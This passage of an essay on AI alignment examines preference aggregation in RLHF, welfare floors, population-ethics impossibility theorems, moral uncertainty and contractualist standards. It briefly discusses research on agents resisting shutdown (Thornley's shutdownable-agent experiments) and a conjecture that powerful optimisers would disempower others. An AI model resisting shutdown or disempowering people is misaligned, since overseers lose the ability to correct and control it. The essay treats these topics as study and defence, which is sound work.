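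With enough data, this method provably ranks answers by average utility if people's utilities are spread symmetrically around the average. Symmetry means that for each person who likes an answer more than average by some amount, someone else likes it less than average by the same amount. Economists often make a similar assumption when they model consumers' choices.

Aouad and colleagues tested the sign estimator on 200 simulated people, each based on a real person's answers to about 500 survey questions. For 43,834 pairs of answers, a language model estimated how likely each simulated person was to prefer one to the other. The researchers measured error as the angle between the learned reward and the true average preference, where 0° is a perfect match and 90° means no relation. The error fell from 63° with standard RLHF to 41° with the sign estimator, and the share of pairs ranked wrongly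 fell from roughly 12 or 13 per cent to 8. The sign estimator also beat a method that tracked individual raters and sorted them into groups.

The sign estimator succeeded even though the simulated preferences were not exactly symmetric, but the simulated people also disagreed fairly little. On average, two of them differed by only 10 percentage points in how likely they were to prefer an answer. The estimator would not help the minority in the 60/40 case, where preferences are lopsided because the majority is 2.8 units above the average and the minority is 4.2 units below it. X wins 53 per cent of the choices, so the estimator picks X.

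### Limits on harm to each person

A designer who has estimated each person's preferences can instead directly limit how much anyone may lose. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) shows that doing this takes a fairly simple calculation if utilities are linear in an answer's features.

They summarise a system by its impact, a list that shows how much of each feature its choices deliver compared with tossing a coin. Write α for the difference in features between two options and p for the probability that the system picks the first. Then

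impact = average of α × (p − ½) over all the questions the system will face

welfare of person n = θₙ · impact

where θₙ lists how much person n values each feature, and the dot means multiplying matching entries and adding up the results. Suppose a system for allocating kidneys gives recipients 2 more years of life than a coin toss would, but picks people who have waited 1 year less. Someone who values a year of life at 3 and a year of waiting at 1 gets a welfare of 2 × 3 − 1 × 1 = 5.

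The system can choose at random, so any mixture of two possible impacts is also possible. The possible impacts form a solid shape with flat sides and no dents, and finding the one with the highest total welfare is a linear optimisation problem, which computers solve efficiently. The problem stays linear if the designer adds a floor for each person, such as "nobody may do worse than with a coin toss". The solution is the same as maximising a weighted sum with extra weight for everyone who would otherwise fall below their floor. Multipliers could never select plan Q, but they work here because the designer accepts random mixtures and evaluates averages. Because the floor applies to an average, it can still allow a serious loss on one question.

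Wojtowicz and colleagues also note that if a system trained with pooled RLHF picks answers with the probabilities that the reward model predicts, the effect is the same as drawing a rater at random for each question and copying that rater's choice. When raters always pick their favourite answer and each has the same influence on every question, this becomes a "random dictatorship", in which one randomly drawn person decides.

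Each row of the next table applies a different rule to the 60/40 case. It gives each group's welfare per person, compared with a coin toss:

| Rule | Chance of X | Majority | Minority | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled reward, followed strictly | 100% | +1.00 | −2.50 | −0.40 |
| Pooled reward, β = 1 | 53% | +0.06 | −0.16 | −0.02 |
| Random dictatorship | 60% | +0.20 | −0.50 | −0.08 |
| Highest average utility | 0% | −1.00 | +2.50 | +0.40 |
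| Highest average, nobody below −0.5 | 25% | −0.50 | +1.25 | +0.20 |
| Highest average, nobody below 0 | 50% | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The minority loses when judgements are pooled, and the majority loses when the rule maximises average utility instead. A strict floor that stops any group's utility from falling below 0 leaves only the coin toss, so nobody gains anything. With many questions, each group can win on the ones it cares about most, and a floor reduces average utility less.

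The researchers applied several rules to real choices from four sources. In the first, people each made about 400 choices between two patients who needed a kidney. In the second, 19 people connected with a food charity each made 45 choices about where donations should go. The third was the Moral Machine survey of trolley problems. In the fourth, 2,387 people chose which language model answers they preferred.

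In the experiments on language model answers, pooled RLHF, random dictatorship and even the rule with the highest total welfare left some people worse off than random choice would have. Welfare floors removed these losses but lowered average welfare, and stricter floors lowered it further. Only a few people needed the protection, and accommodating them left everyone else worse off. The experiments set floors for individuals, but the same calculation can set a floor for a group by using its average preference.

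Random dictatorship lost 15.7 per cent of the best possible total welfare for kidneys, 26.0 per cent for language model answers, 31.0 per cent for food donations and 41.8 per cent for trolley problems. The losses were larger where majorities were narrower. These figures apply to pooled RLHF only in the special case where it amounts to a random dictatorship.

Random dictatorship has an advantage over rules that count strength of preference because nobody can gain by lying. If the system maximises reported utility, members of the majority can claim to prefer X by 20 units instead of 2 and get their way. A random draw uses only which answer each person prefers, so exaggeration achieves nothing. But ignoring strength of preference also leaves a minority with intense preferences unprotected.

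Floors can only protect preferences the system has measured correctly. The linear model correctly predicted 87.8 per cent of new choices about kidneys but only 60.1 per cent for trolley problems, where guessing would give 50 per cent. A floor based on such poor estimates may not protect anyone's real interests. More complicated models did no better on the trolley problems, probably because each person had answered too few questions.

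### Does a vote avoid the moral question?

None of these methods is neutral. In the 60/40 case, the chance of X ranges from 0 to 100 per cent depending on the method, and the raters' choices do not determine which method to use.

*Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (2024), a position paper by Vincent Conitzer and colleagues, argues that developers should use social choice theory to help decide who gives input, what kind of feedback to collect and how to combine it. The case for this is strong because developers make these decisions anyway, even if only by hiring certain raters and using the standard formula. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026), a survey, adds that the theory identifies conditions under which a method is certain to fail, so developers can learn of a flaw before training.

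Baum and Slavkovik (2025), in *Aggregation Problems in Machine Ethics and AI Alignment*, argue that a collective procedure cannot bypass disputes about ethics. Someone must still decide who has a say, how to measure people's views and which procedure to use, and each is a moral decision. In their view, replacing moral reasoning with a vote "merely relocates it", often to where it is harder to see.

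Social aggregation combines different people's views, while value aggregation weighs the considerations for and against an option. For example, a system may have to decide whether to remove a post with the "Napalm Girl" photograph from the Vietnam War. The photograph documents the horror of war, but it shows a naked child, who is now a woman and still alive. A rater who votes to keep the post has already weighed these points. The pooled votes record the raters' verdicts but not their reasons, so a developer cannot tell whether they cared about history or just did not mind the nudity. A system trained on those votes may misjudge the next photograph.

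The stage at which people vote can also change the result. Suppose a platform removes a photograph only if it violates someone's privacy and children are likely to see it. Three moderators judge a case:

| Moderator | Violates privacy? | Children likely to see it? | Remove? |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | yes | yes | yes |
| Second | yes | no | no |
| Third | no | yes | no |
| Majority | yes | yes | no |

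If the moderators vote on each of the two conditions, both pass and the photograph is removed, but if they vote directly on removal, it stays. Philosophers call this the discursive dilemma. A developer's choice to collect only final verdicts can therefore decide the outcome.

Voting on the procedure does not solve the problem, because in the 60/40 case the majority could vote for a rule that gives X. But Baum and Slavkovik's argument does not show that designers should go back to writing down a moral theory. People disagree about theories too, and Baum and Slavkovik favour neither approach. Conitzer and colleagues' proposal remains useful if its purpose is to make these decisions in the open. Wojtowicz and colleagues make a similar point about RLHF, where who happens to be a rater already determines how much influence everyone has.

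### Trade-offs in existing language models

Researchers can also examine which trade-offs a finished language model makes between groups, regardless of whether it learned them from raters' judgements or from its training text. *Utility Engineering* (2025), by Mantas Mazeika and colleagues, asked models to choose between many pairs of outcomes and fitted utilities to the choices. It concludes that language models develop coherent value systems during training, and that these do more than repeat biases in the data.

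The paper also calculates exchange rates between lives. For GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, it reports that one life in Japan was worth roughly ten in the United States. To get such a figure, the researchers ask the model to choose between saving different numbers of people from different countries. They then describe the utility of saving N people from a country as a × ln N + b, where ln is the natural logarithm, and find the numbers at which two countries have equal utility. If a is the same for both countries, the exchange rate is

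e^(difference in b ÷ a)

Small differences in choices can produce large exchange rates if a model responds only weakly to numbers. Suppose a is 0.5 and b is 1.15 higher for Japan. The exchange rate is then 10 to 1, but by the Bradley-Terry formula the model picks Japan only 76 per cent of the time when equal numbers are at stake. If a different wording lowered this to 59 per cent, the exchange rate would fall to about 2 to 1. An exchange rate of 10 to 1 can therefore come from a much weaker preference than it suggests.

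The format of the question also affects the result. A model that must name one of two groups cannot answer that their lives are equally valuable, so a slight association with a country's name can decide its choice. In 2025, Ariba Khan, Stephen Casper and Dylan Hadfield-Menell found that measurements of models' apparent cultural preferences were very sensitive to minor changes in method, though this does not prove that every measured trade-off is an artefact. An exchange rate therefore deserves little trust unless it holds when the wording, order and answer format change, including when the model has the option to treat the groups equally.

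Even a stable exchange rate would describe only a model's answers to hypothetical questions. A model that favours one country when asked whom to save may still divide a clinic's budget evenly, or it may show a bias there that did not appear in its answers. Developers have also replaced the models in the 2025 paper, so its figures cannot be assumed to apply to newer ones.

Mazeika and colleagues propose changing a model's utilities directly, and have tested this by training a model to match the choices of a simulated citizens' assembly. Developers who follow this proposal would have to decide who sits in the assembly and how to combine its members' votes.

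## What if no consistent moral objective is acceptable?

Designers who choose a welfare rule, or learn one from people, assume that at least one acceptable rule exists. Eckersley (2019), in *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*, doubts this for decisions about human lives. He argues that high-stakes systems should not use an objective that ranks every pair of outcomes as better, worse or equally good. His examples are autonomous weapons, tools that estimate a defendant's risk of reoffending, systems that allocate doctors' time and money, and AI that takes important actions without its designers' input.

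His evidence comes from population ethics, the study of how to compare outcomes in which different numbers of people exist. Arrhenius (1999) points out in *An Impossibility Theorem in Population Axiology with Weak Ordering Assumptions* that theorems in this field hold even when we can compare welfare between people, whereas designers can hope to escape Arrow's theorem by making such comparisons.

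### Four conditions and a cycle

The philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius has published six theorems of this kind, and a thesis, Arrhenius (2000), contains early versions of four. Eckersley relies partly on the second, for which Thomas, in *Reconstructing Arrhenius's Impossibility Theorems*, gives a short proof. It has four conditions, all of which assume that nothing but welfare and numbers of people differs between the outcomes:

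- Quality: there is at least one population, with the same very high welfare for everyone, that is at least as good as any population of people whose lives are barely worth living.
- Dominance Addition: if everyone becomes better off and extra people with lives worth living join them, the result is at least as good as before.
- Inequality Aversion: take any high, middle and low level of welfare, and any number of people at the high level. There is some number of people at the low level such that it would be at least as good if both groups were at the middle level.
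- Egalitarian Dominance: if two populations are the same size, and everyone in one has the same welfare, which is higher than anyone's in the other, the equal population is better.

Suppose we measure welfare over a whole life, so that 100 is an excellent life, 0 is neutral, and 1, 2 and 3 are barely worth living. Suppose also that a million people at 100 are a population of the kind Quality describes. The other three conditions then lead step by step to a population that Quality says cannot be better:

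| Population | Members | Comparison | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| K | 1 million at 100 | at least as good as N | Quality |
| L | 1 million at 101, 99 million at 1 | at least as good as K | Dominance Addition |
| M | 100 million at 2 | at least as good as L | Inequality Aversion |
| N | 100 million at 3 | better than M | Egalitarian Dominance |

In the step from L to M, a million people lose 99 points each and 99 million people gain 1 point each, so total welfare stays the same and the inequality disappears. Someone who thinks 99 million is too few can use a larger number, because Inequality Aversion guarantees that some number is enough. If "at least as good as" is transitive, N is better than K. But Quality requires K to be at least as good as N, so no ranking meets all four conditions.

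Every rule must therefore break at least one of them. Total welfare breaks Quality, because N has a total of 300 million and K only 100 million. It implies that for any population with excellent lives, there is a better one in which everybody's life is barely worth living, which the philosopher Derek Parfit called the Repugnant Conclusion. Average welfare breaks Dominance Addition, because the average falls from 100 in K to 2 in L. A rule that ranks populations only by their best-off person breaks Inequality Aversion, and a rule that ranks all populations as equally good breaks Egalitarian Dominance.

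One could try to keep all four conditions by giving up transitivity and letting "better than" form a cycle. Arrhenius objects in *Population Paradoxes without Transitivity* (2022) that a machine choosing among K, L, M and N would then have no option that is at least as good as all the others. If right actions are those with the best outcomes, whatever it did would be wrong. He also argues that similar paradoxes arise for principles about which actions are right, even without transitivity.

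### Why at least two conditions must stay unsettled

Eckersley proposes treating such a cycle as a sign that we should be uncertain. A ranking can leave two outcomes incomparable, meaning that neither is better and they are not equally good. If Quality requires K to be at least as good as N but the ranking leaves them incomparable, the ranking neither meets nor reverses the condition, and we can call the condition unsettled.

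He proves that leaving one condition unsettled is never enough. Suppose the conditions require

w₁ ≤ w₂ ≤ … ≤ wₙ and wₙ ≤ w₁

where ≤ means "is at most as good as" and at least one step is strict. Assume that only the last condition is unsettled, so wₙ and w₁ are incomparable. The ranking meets all the other conditions, so by transitivity w₁ ≤ wₙ. But then wₙ and w₁ are comparable after all, which contradicts the assumption. We can start the cycle at any point, so the proof works for whichever condition we try to leave unsettled.

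In the example, a designer who is unsure only about Quality must still accept that L is at least as good as K, M is at least as good as L, and N is better than M. It follows that N is better than K, so Quality is false rather than uncertain. The designer can avoid this by also doubting Dominance Addition and leaving K incomparable with the other three populations. Eckersley mentions a theory of this general kind by the philosopher John Broome, in which it is vague how good a life must be for adding it to be neutral.

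This eases the conflict but does not remove it. Arrhenius's 1999 theorem uses five related conditions and shows that no ranking meets them all, even if some populations are incomparable. A designer who leaves two of the conditions unsettled stops affirming them but does not have to deny them.

Eckersley also considers a machine that assigns probabilities to complete rankings. If n conditions form a cycle, every complete ranking violates at least one of them, so their probabilities of violation add up to at least 1. At least one condition must therefore have a probability of 1/n or more of being violated. With our four conditions, that probability is at least 25 per cent.

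### Systems that do not affect who exists

The clinic planner serves the same 100 residents under every plan, so the theorem does not apply to it. Dominance Addition never comes into play because no plan adds people, and Quality only has to hold between populations of the same size. Total welfare meets all the remaining conditions, as does the sum of the square roots of each resident's welfare, which gives priority to the worse off. A designer who dislikes both rules needs an argument other than this theorem to reject them.

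Eckersley expects similar impossibility results for other competing values, such as freedom and knowledge, and cites the conflicting fairness criteria for predictions. This is reasonable, but each case needs its own proof. The fairness results, for example, don't show that every way of choosing among the criteria is unacceptable.

Systems that affect who exists include any that allocate fertility treatment or antenatal care, and even small decisions can violate a condition. Suppose a town has 100 residents with a lifetime welfare of 80 each. A fertility clinic would raise each resident's welfare to 80.1 and lead to the birth of one child with a welfare of 60. Average welfare would fall from 80 to (8,010 + 60) ÷ 101 = 79.9, so a planner that maximises the average would not open the clinic.

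A planner that maximises total welfare would open it. The planner would also take one point of welfare from every resident to bring about two more births at 60 points each, because the 120 points gained exceed the 100 lost. Many people would object to this, although it violates none of the four conditions. This town will never have to choose between a million excellent lives and 100 million poor ones, but a limited system can avoid such extreme cases in the theorem and still face contested questions about creating people.

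### Accepting the Repugnant Conclusion

Some philosophers respond to the theorem by rejecting Quality. Michael Huemer defended the Repugnant Conclusion in 2008, partly by arguing that our intuitions about very large numbers are unreliable. We can picture a million people living good lives, but our mental picture of 100 million is hardly any different. In 2021 a large group of philosophers and economists, who disagreed about much else, published a joint statement that a theory is not inadequate just because it implies the Repugnant Conclusion.

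Rejecting Quality is coherent, but it has further unwelcome consequences. In Thomas's reconstruction of Arrhenius's fifth theorem, Dominance Addition, Egalitarian Dominance and two conditions about trade-offs between people together imply the "Very Repugnant Conclusion". This says that for any number of excellent lives and any number of terrible ones, a population of those terrible lives and enough lives barely worth living is better than the excellent lives alone. By total welfare, a million people at −100 and 67 million at 3 are better than a million at 100, because their total is 101 million rather than 100 million. *The impossibility of a satisfactory population ethics* (Arrhenius, 2011) likewise replaces the demand to avoid the Repugnant Conclusion with a weaker one and derives another impossibility, the sixth theorem. Thomas found a mistake in the proof, but proved a slightly weaker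 result.

Others reject Inequality Aversion. Thornley explains in *The Impossibility of a Satisfactory Population Prospect Axiology (Independently of Finite Fine-Grainedness)* that Arrhenius's theorems assume that a finite series of slight changes can lead from any level of welfare to any other. Roger Crisp's example casts doubt on this assumption, because many people would choose the composer Haydn's 77 years over an oyster's life of mild pleasure, however long the oyster lived. Lexical Totalism compares populations by their total of higher goods, such as love and autonomy, and uses lower goods, such as mild pleasure, only to break ties. If only excellent lives contain higher goods, K is better than N, and no number of small gains justifies the step from L to M.

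Thornley replies that real actions only make outcomes more or less likely. He rewrites the trade-off conditions so that enough benefit to others can outweigh a slightly higher risk of a loss for one person. The new conditions are plausible even if no benefit could outweigh the loss itself, and they extend the impossibility result to lexical views.

Eckersley thinks it would be irresponsible to build one of the unwelcome conclusions into a machine while people disagree about which to accept. This is a good reason for caution with a system that could greatly change how many people ever live, but it is less persuasive for a health planner. Leaving the conditions unsettled is also a contested position, and the planner still has to decide whether to fund the fertility clinic. Its designers could reasonably accept total welfare as the objective for a narrow range of decisions, if they disclose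 this publicly and limit what the planner may decide.

### Learning from people who hold all four views

A reward model gives each outcome one number, so it cannot represent a cycle of preferences. Suppose 90 per cent of raters follow the relevant condition in each of the four comparisons, and developers fit the Bradley-Terry formula to the same number of choices for each pair. K, L, M and N then win equally often, so they all get the same reward. The model therefore predicts an even split on every pair, although raters split 90 to 10 on each one.

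The result is worse if developers never ask raters to compare K and N directly. The model fits the other three comparisons perfectly, adds up the differences in reward, and predicts that 99.9 per cent of raters will prefer N to K, when 90 per cent would actually prefer K. A system trained on these choices would learn the Repugnant Conclusion even though most raters reject it.

Eckersley therefore argues that a system that learns its objective must either violate some of people's moral judgements or include uncertainty in its output. He also notes that pooling the preferences of people alive today may leave future people without a say. In *Mental Time-Travel, Semantic Flexibility, and A.I. Ethics*, Arvan adds that a machine that learns morality from human behaviour would probably reproduce human wrongs, and might magnify them by planning better than we do.

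### Rankings with gaps

A machine with an incomplete ranking can rule out every option worse than another available one. This often leaves several options, none of which it ranks above another. Eckersley suggests that the machine could then do nothing, ask a person, choose at random, search for a clearly better option, treat the remaining options as equally good, or do research to settle the question. He concedes that none of these is ideal. If a patient is waiting, for instance, doing nothing is also a choice.

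Economists have long worried that gaps in a ranking can lead to losses. Suppose the clinic planner cannot compare plan P, which gives the two districts benefits of (10, 1), with plan R, which gives them (6, 6). It also cannot compare R with P+, a slightly better version of P that gives (10.1, 1.1). If the planner starts with P+ and is offered R in exchange, it may accept, since it does not rank R as worse. If it is then offered P in exchange for R, it may accept again for the same reason. It ends up with P, which is worse than P+ for both districts.

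The loss is possible but not certain, because the ranking permits each swap without requiring it. The planner can prevent the loss by never choosing an option that is worse than one it has already turned down. After swapping P+ for R, it would refuse P. Elliott Thornley defended a rule of this kind in 2023, and Sami Petersen worked out a formal version. But Johan Gustafsson had argued in *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022) that a rational choice should depend only on what can still happen, so options the planner has already given up should not matter.

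We think a machine has good reason to remember the options it turned down if this saves both districts from a loss. But as the planner turns down more options, the rule excludes more of its later choices, and the planner may begin to behave as if its ranking had fewer gaps. The designer must also make sure the record survives when someone restarts or copies the machine.

This approach uses a set of utility functions rather than a single one. Under mild technical conditions, such a set can represent any ranking that meets the axioms of expected utility apart from completeness. One lottery is then at least as good as another only when its expected utility is at least as high under every function in the set. The clinic officials who were sure only that a point in B is worth between 0.5 and 2 points in A had such a set. If the functions rank options differently too often, though, the machine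 gets little guidance.

Thornley and colleagues tested incomplete preferences in *Towards Shutdownable Agents via Stochastic Choice* (2024). They trained simple agents in grid worlds to collect coins efficiently while having no preference about how long an episode lasted, so that the agents would not try to stop people from switching them off. The training reward for a given length fell each time an agent chose it again within a series of episodes. The agents learned to collect coins efficiently and to choose between shorter and longer episodes at random. Ordinary reward maximisation therefore produced behaviour that shows a gap in the agents' preferences. The tasks were very simple and did not involve moral conflict.

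### Weighing moral theories

A designer who is unsure which moral theory is right can give each one a credence, the probability that it is correct. Baum and Slavkovik describe a formula that covers uncertainty about both facts and morality:

u(a) = Σ Pr(c, v) × v(a, c)

Here a is an action, c a possible situation, v a moral theory's way of valuing actions, and Pr(c, v) the probability that both c and v are correct. The machine chooses the action with the highest sum. The sum is a utility function, even though it combines several theories.

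The main difficulty is that the theories do not share a scale. Suppose the clinic planner has a credence of 60 per cent in the utilitarian view and 40 per cent in maximin. We can express the utilitarian view as total or average benefit, which makes no difference to how a utilitarian ranks the plans:

| Plan | Score using total benefit | Score using average benefit |
|---|---|---|
| P | 0.6 × 820 + 0.4 × 1 = 492.4 | 0.6 × 8.2 + 0.4 × 1 = 5.32 |
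| Q | 0.6 × 700 + 0.4 × 3 = 421.2 | 0.6 × 7 + 0.4 × 3 = 5.40 |
| R | 0.6 × 600 + 0.4 × 6 = 362.4 | 0.6 × 6 + 0.4 × 6 = 6.00 |

The planner chooses P when it compares total welfare and R when it compares average welfare. When population size can vary, a theory with unlimited stakes can determine the choice even if its credence is tiny. Suppose a machine gives 1 per cent credence to the total view and 99 per cent to the average view, and treats a point of total welfare as equal to a point of average welfare. Choosing N over K loses about 96 points on the average view and gains 2 million on the total view, so the machine chooses N. Eckersley makes this objection to weighted combinations of theories in general.

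He also conjectures, without proof, that powerful agents with objectives that are certain and open-ended will almost always try to disempower others, while agents with uncertain objectives mostly will not. A machine that maximises the credence-weighted sum accounts for moral uncertainty but still maximises one fixed quantity, so it is unclear why it would be less likely to disempower others.

### Letting theories vote

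Adrien Ecoffet and Joel Lehman compared two voting methods in *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty* (2021). They trained agents in small grid worlds based on trolley problems, in which a runaway trolley threatens several people and the agent can save them by harming someone else. They divided each agent's credence between a utilitarian theory and one that forbids causing harm.

In Nash voting, each theory has influence in proportion to its credence, and a learned policy determines how that influence is used. When agents using this method chose between two actions, they followed the theory with more credence, however many lives were at stake. They also failed to choose a compromise that was acceptable under both theories. In variance voting, the designer first rescales the theories' values to give them equal variance. Agents using this method responded to the number of lives and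 chose the compromise, but adding an option that neither theory favoured could change their decision.

With the clinic plans, P wins if we rescale both theories in this way and keep the 60/40 credences. If we then add a plan that closes both clinics and gives everyone 0, R wins, even though both theories rank the new plan last. This happens because the new plan stretches the utilitarian scale more than the maximin scale, so a given difference in average benefit counts for less.

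Variance voting still maximises a number in each situation, although that number depends on the available options. Nash voting need not correspond to any single utility function, because the outcome depends on how the theories use their influence against one another. The experiments show specific failures, but they reduced each moral theory to a few numbers, so we cannot infer from them how well either method would handle a real moral disagreement.

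### Settling for enough, or asking someone

Satisficing, discussed earlier as a way to save computation, can also be a response to moral uncertainty. Eckersley suggests, among other options, choosing at random from the actions that are sufficiently likely to be best, with a higher chance for the more likely ones. This avoids favouring the same moral view every time. But if the machine scores actions and accepts any above a cut-off, it still relies on a utility function.

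The form of the cut-off can determine which actions are permissible. Baum and Slavkovik apply two versions to a post of the "Napalm Girl" photograph. Keeping the post has two considerations for it and one against, while removing it has one for and one against. If an option needs two favourable considerations, only keeping the post is permissible. If any unfavourable consideration rules an option out, neither is permissible, and the system needs a fallback, such as choosing the least objectionable option or asking a person.

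Eckersley gives a simple rule for when a machine should ask for supervision. It takes the action most likely to be best if that action's probability exceeds the next most likely one's by a set margin, and otherwise asks. With a margin of 30 percentage points, it would act on a 70/30 split but ask about a 60/40 split. Suppose a hospital system makes 10,000 decisions a day and refers 2 per cent of them to staff. At ten minutes each, the 200 referrals take about 33 hours, which is more than four people can do in an eight-hour day. Staff who fall behind may start to approve whatever the machine suggests.

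Eckersley acknowledges that people can miss important moral principles and often fail to question decision-support tools. People can also go round the cycle from K to N one reasonable-looking step at a time, particularly if different people approve each step. Referring a decision to a person works best when that person knows something the machine does not, such as what a patient wants, and has time to use it. It does not settle questions on which people's own principles conflict.

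A machine can refer cases to a person without using a utility function, because its designer can list the kinds of case that require a person's decision. But a machine that refers a case only when it predicts that the answer will raise its score is still maximising that score. This is how the planner worked when it was uncertain whether district B counted.

### Standards that fit a role

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Tan Zhi-Xuan, Micah Carroll, Matija Franklin and Hal Ashton, 2024) argues that preferences do not capture everything people value, that some values may be incommensurable, and that a rational agent need not maximise expected utility. It proposes instead that an AI system should follow standards appropriate to its social role, and that the people it affects should negotiate and agree on those standards. A clinic planner would then have different duties from a personal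 assistant.

Under contractualism, an act is acceptable if it follows principles that people could justify to one another. This gives a different answer from maximising total utility in Scanlon's case of Jones, who is in agony while a great many people watch a football match. Helping him immediately would interrupt the broadcast, but each viewer could complain only about missing part of the match, which is less serious than Jones's agony. Contractualism does not add the viewers' complaints together, so Jones does not have to wait.

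For the clinic, the districts might agree that everyone must be able to reach a doctor at night and that any further money should go where it does the most good. The planner then chooses Q, as it did under a minimum benefit for district B. The standard rules out P without ranking all possible populations. But the second half of the agreement is a utility function, which the planner maximises within the limits set by the first.

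The agreement may be hard to reach or to apply. District A can hold out for P if it does well without a deal, and people who do not yet exist cannot negotiate at all. Arvan describes a further problem with principles in general. If designers define every term strictly, the machine will follow the words even where they make no sense, but if they leave the terms open, it may find a loophole that permits something terrible. Arvan proposes that machines imitate how people negotiate and renegotiate what a principle means, by imagining different pasts and futures.

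*Resource-Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment* (2025), by Sydney Levine and colleagues, proposes that machines estimate what the parties would agree to, because reaching real agreement takes a lot of time and effort. When a full analysis would take too long, the machines would use shortcuts such as established rules. A machine that makes the estimate by finding the option with the largest product of everyone's gains is maximising Nash welfare, but one that checks whether an existing rule covers the case need not maximise anything.

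*Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture* (2025), which also tested calculated ethical weights, describes an early test of a similar design. One of its agents learned from case-by-case feedback which facts create which obligations, then pursued its task only in ways that respected those obligations. The agent still learned its task by maximising reward, but its obligations came from explicit reasons that a person can inspect and correct. The simulated world contained only a few duties and the feedback came from a single source, so the experiments did not test how people with conflicting interests would agree on the standards.
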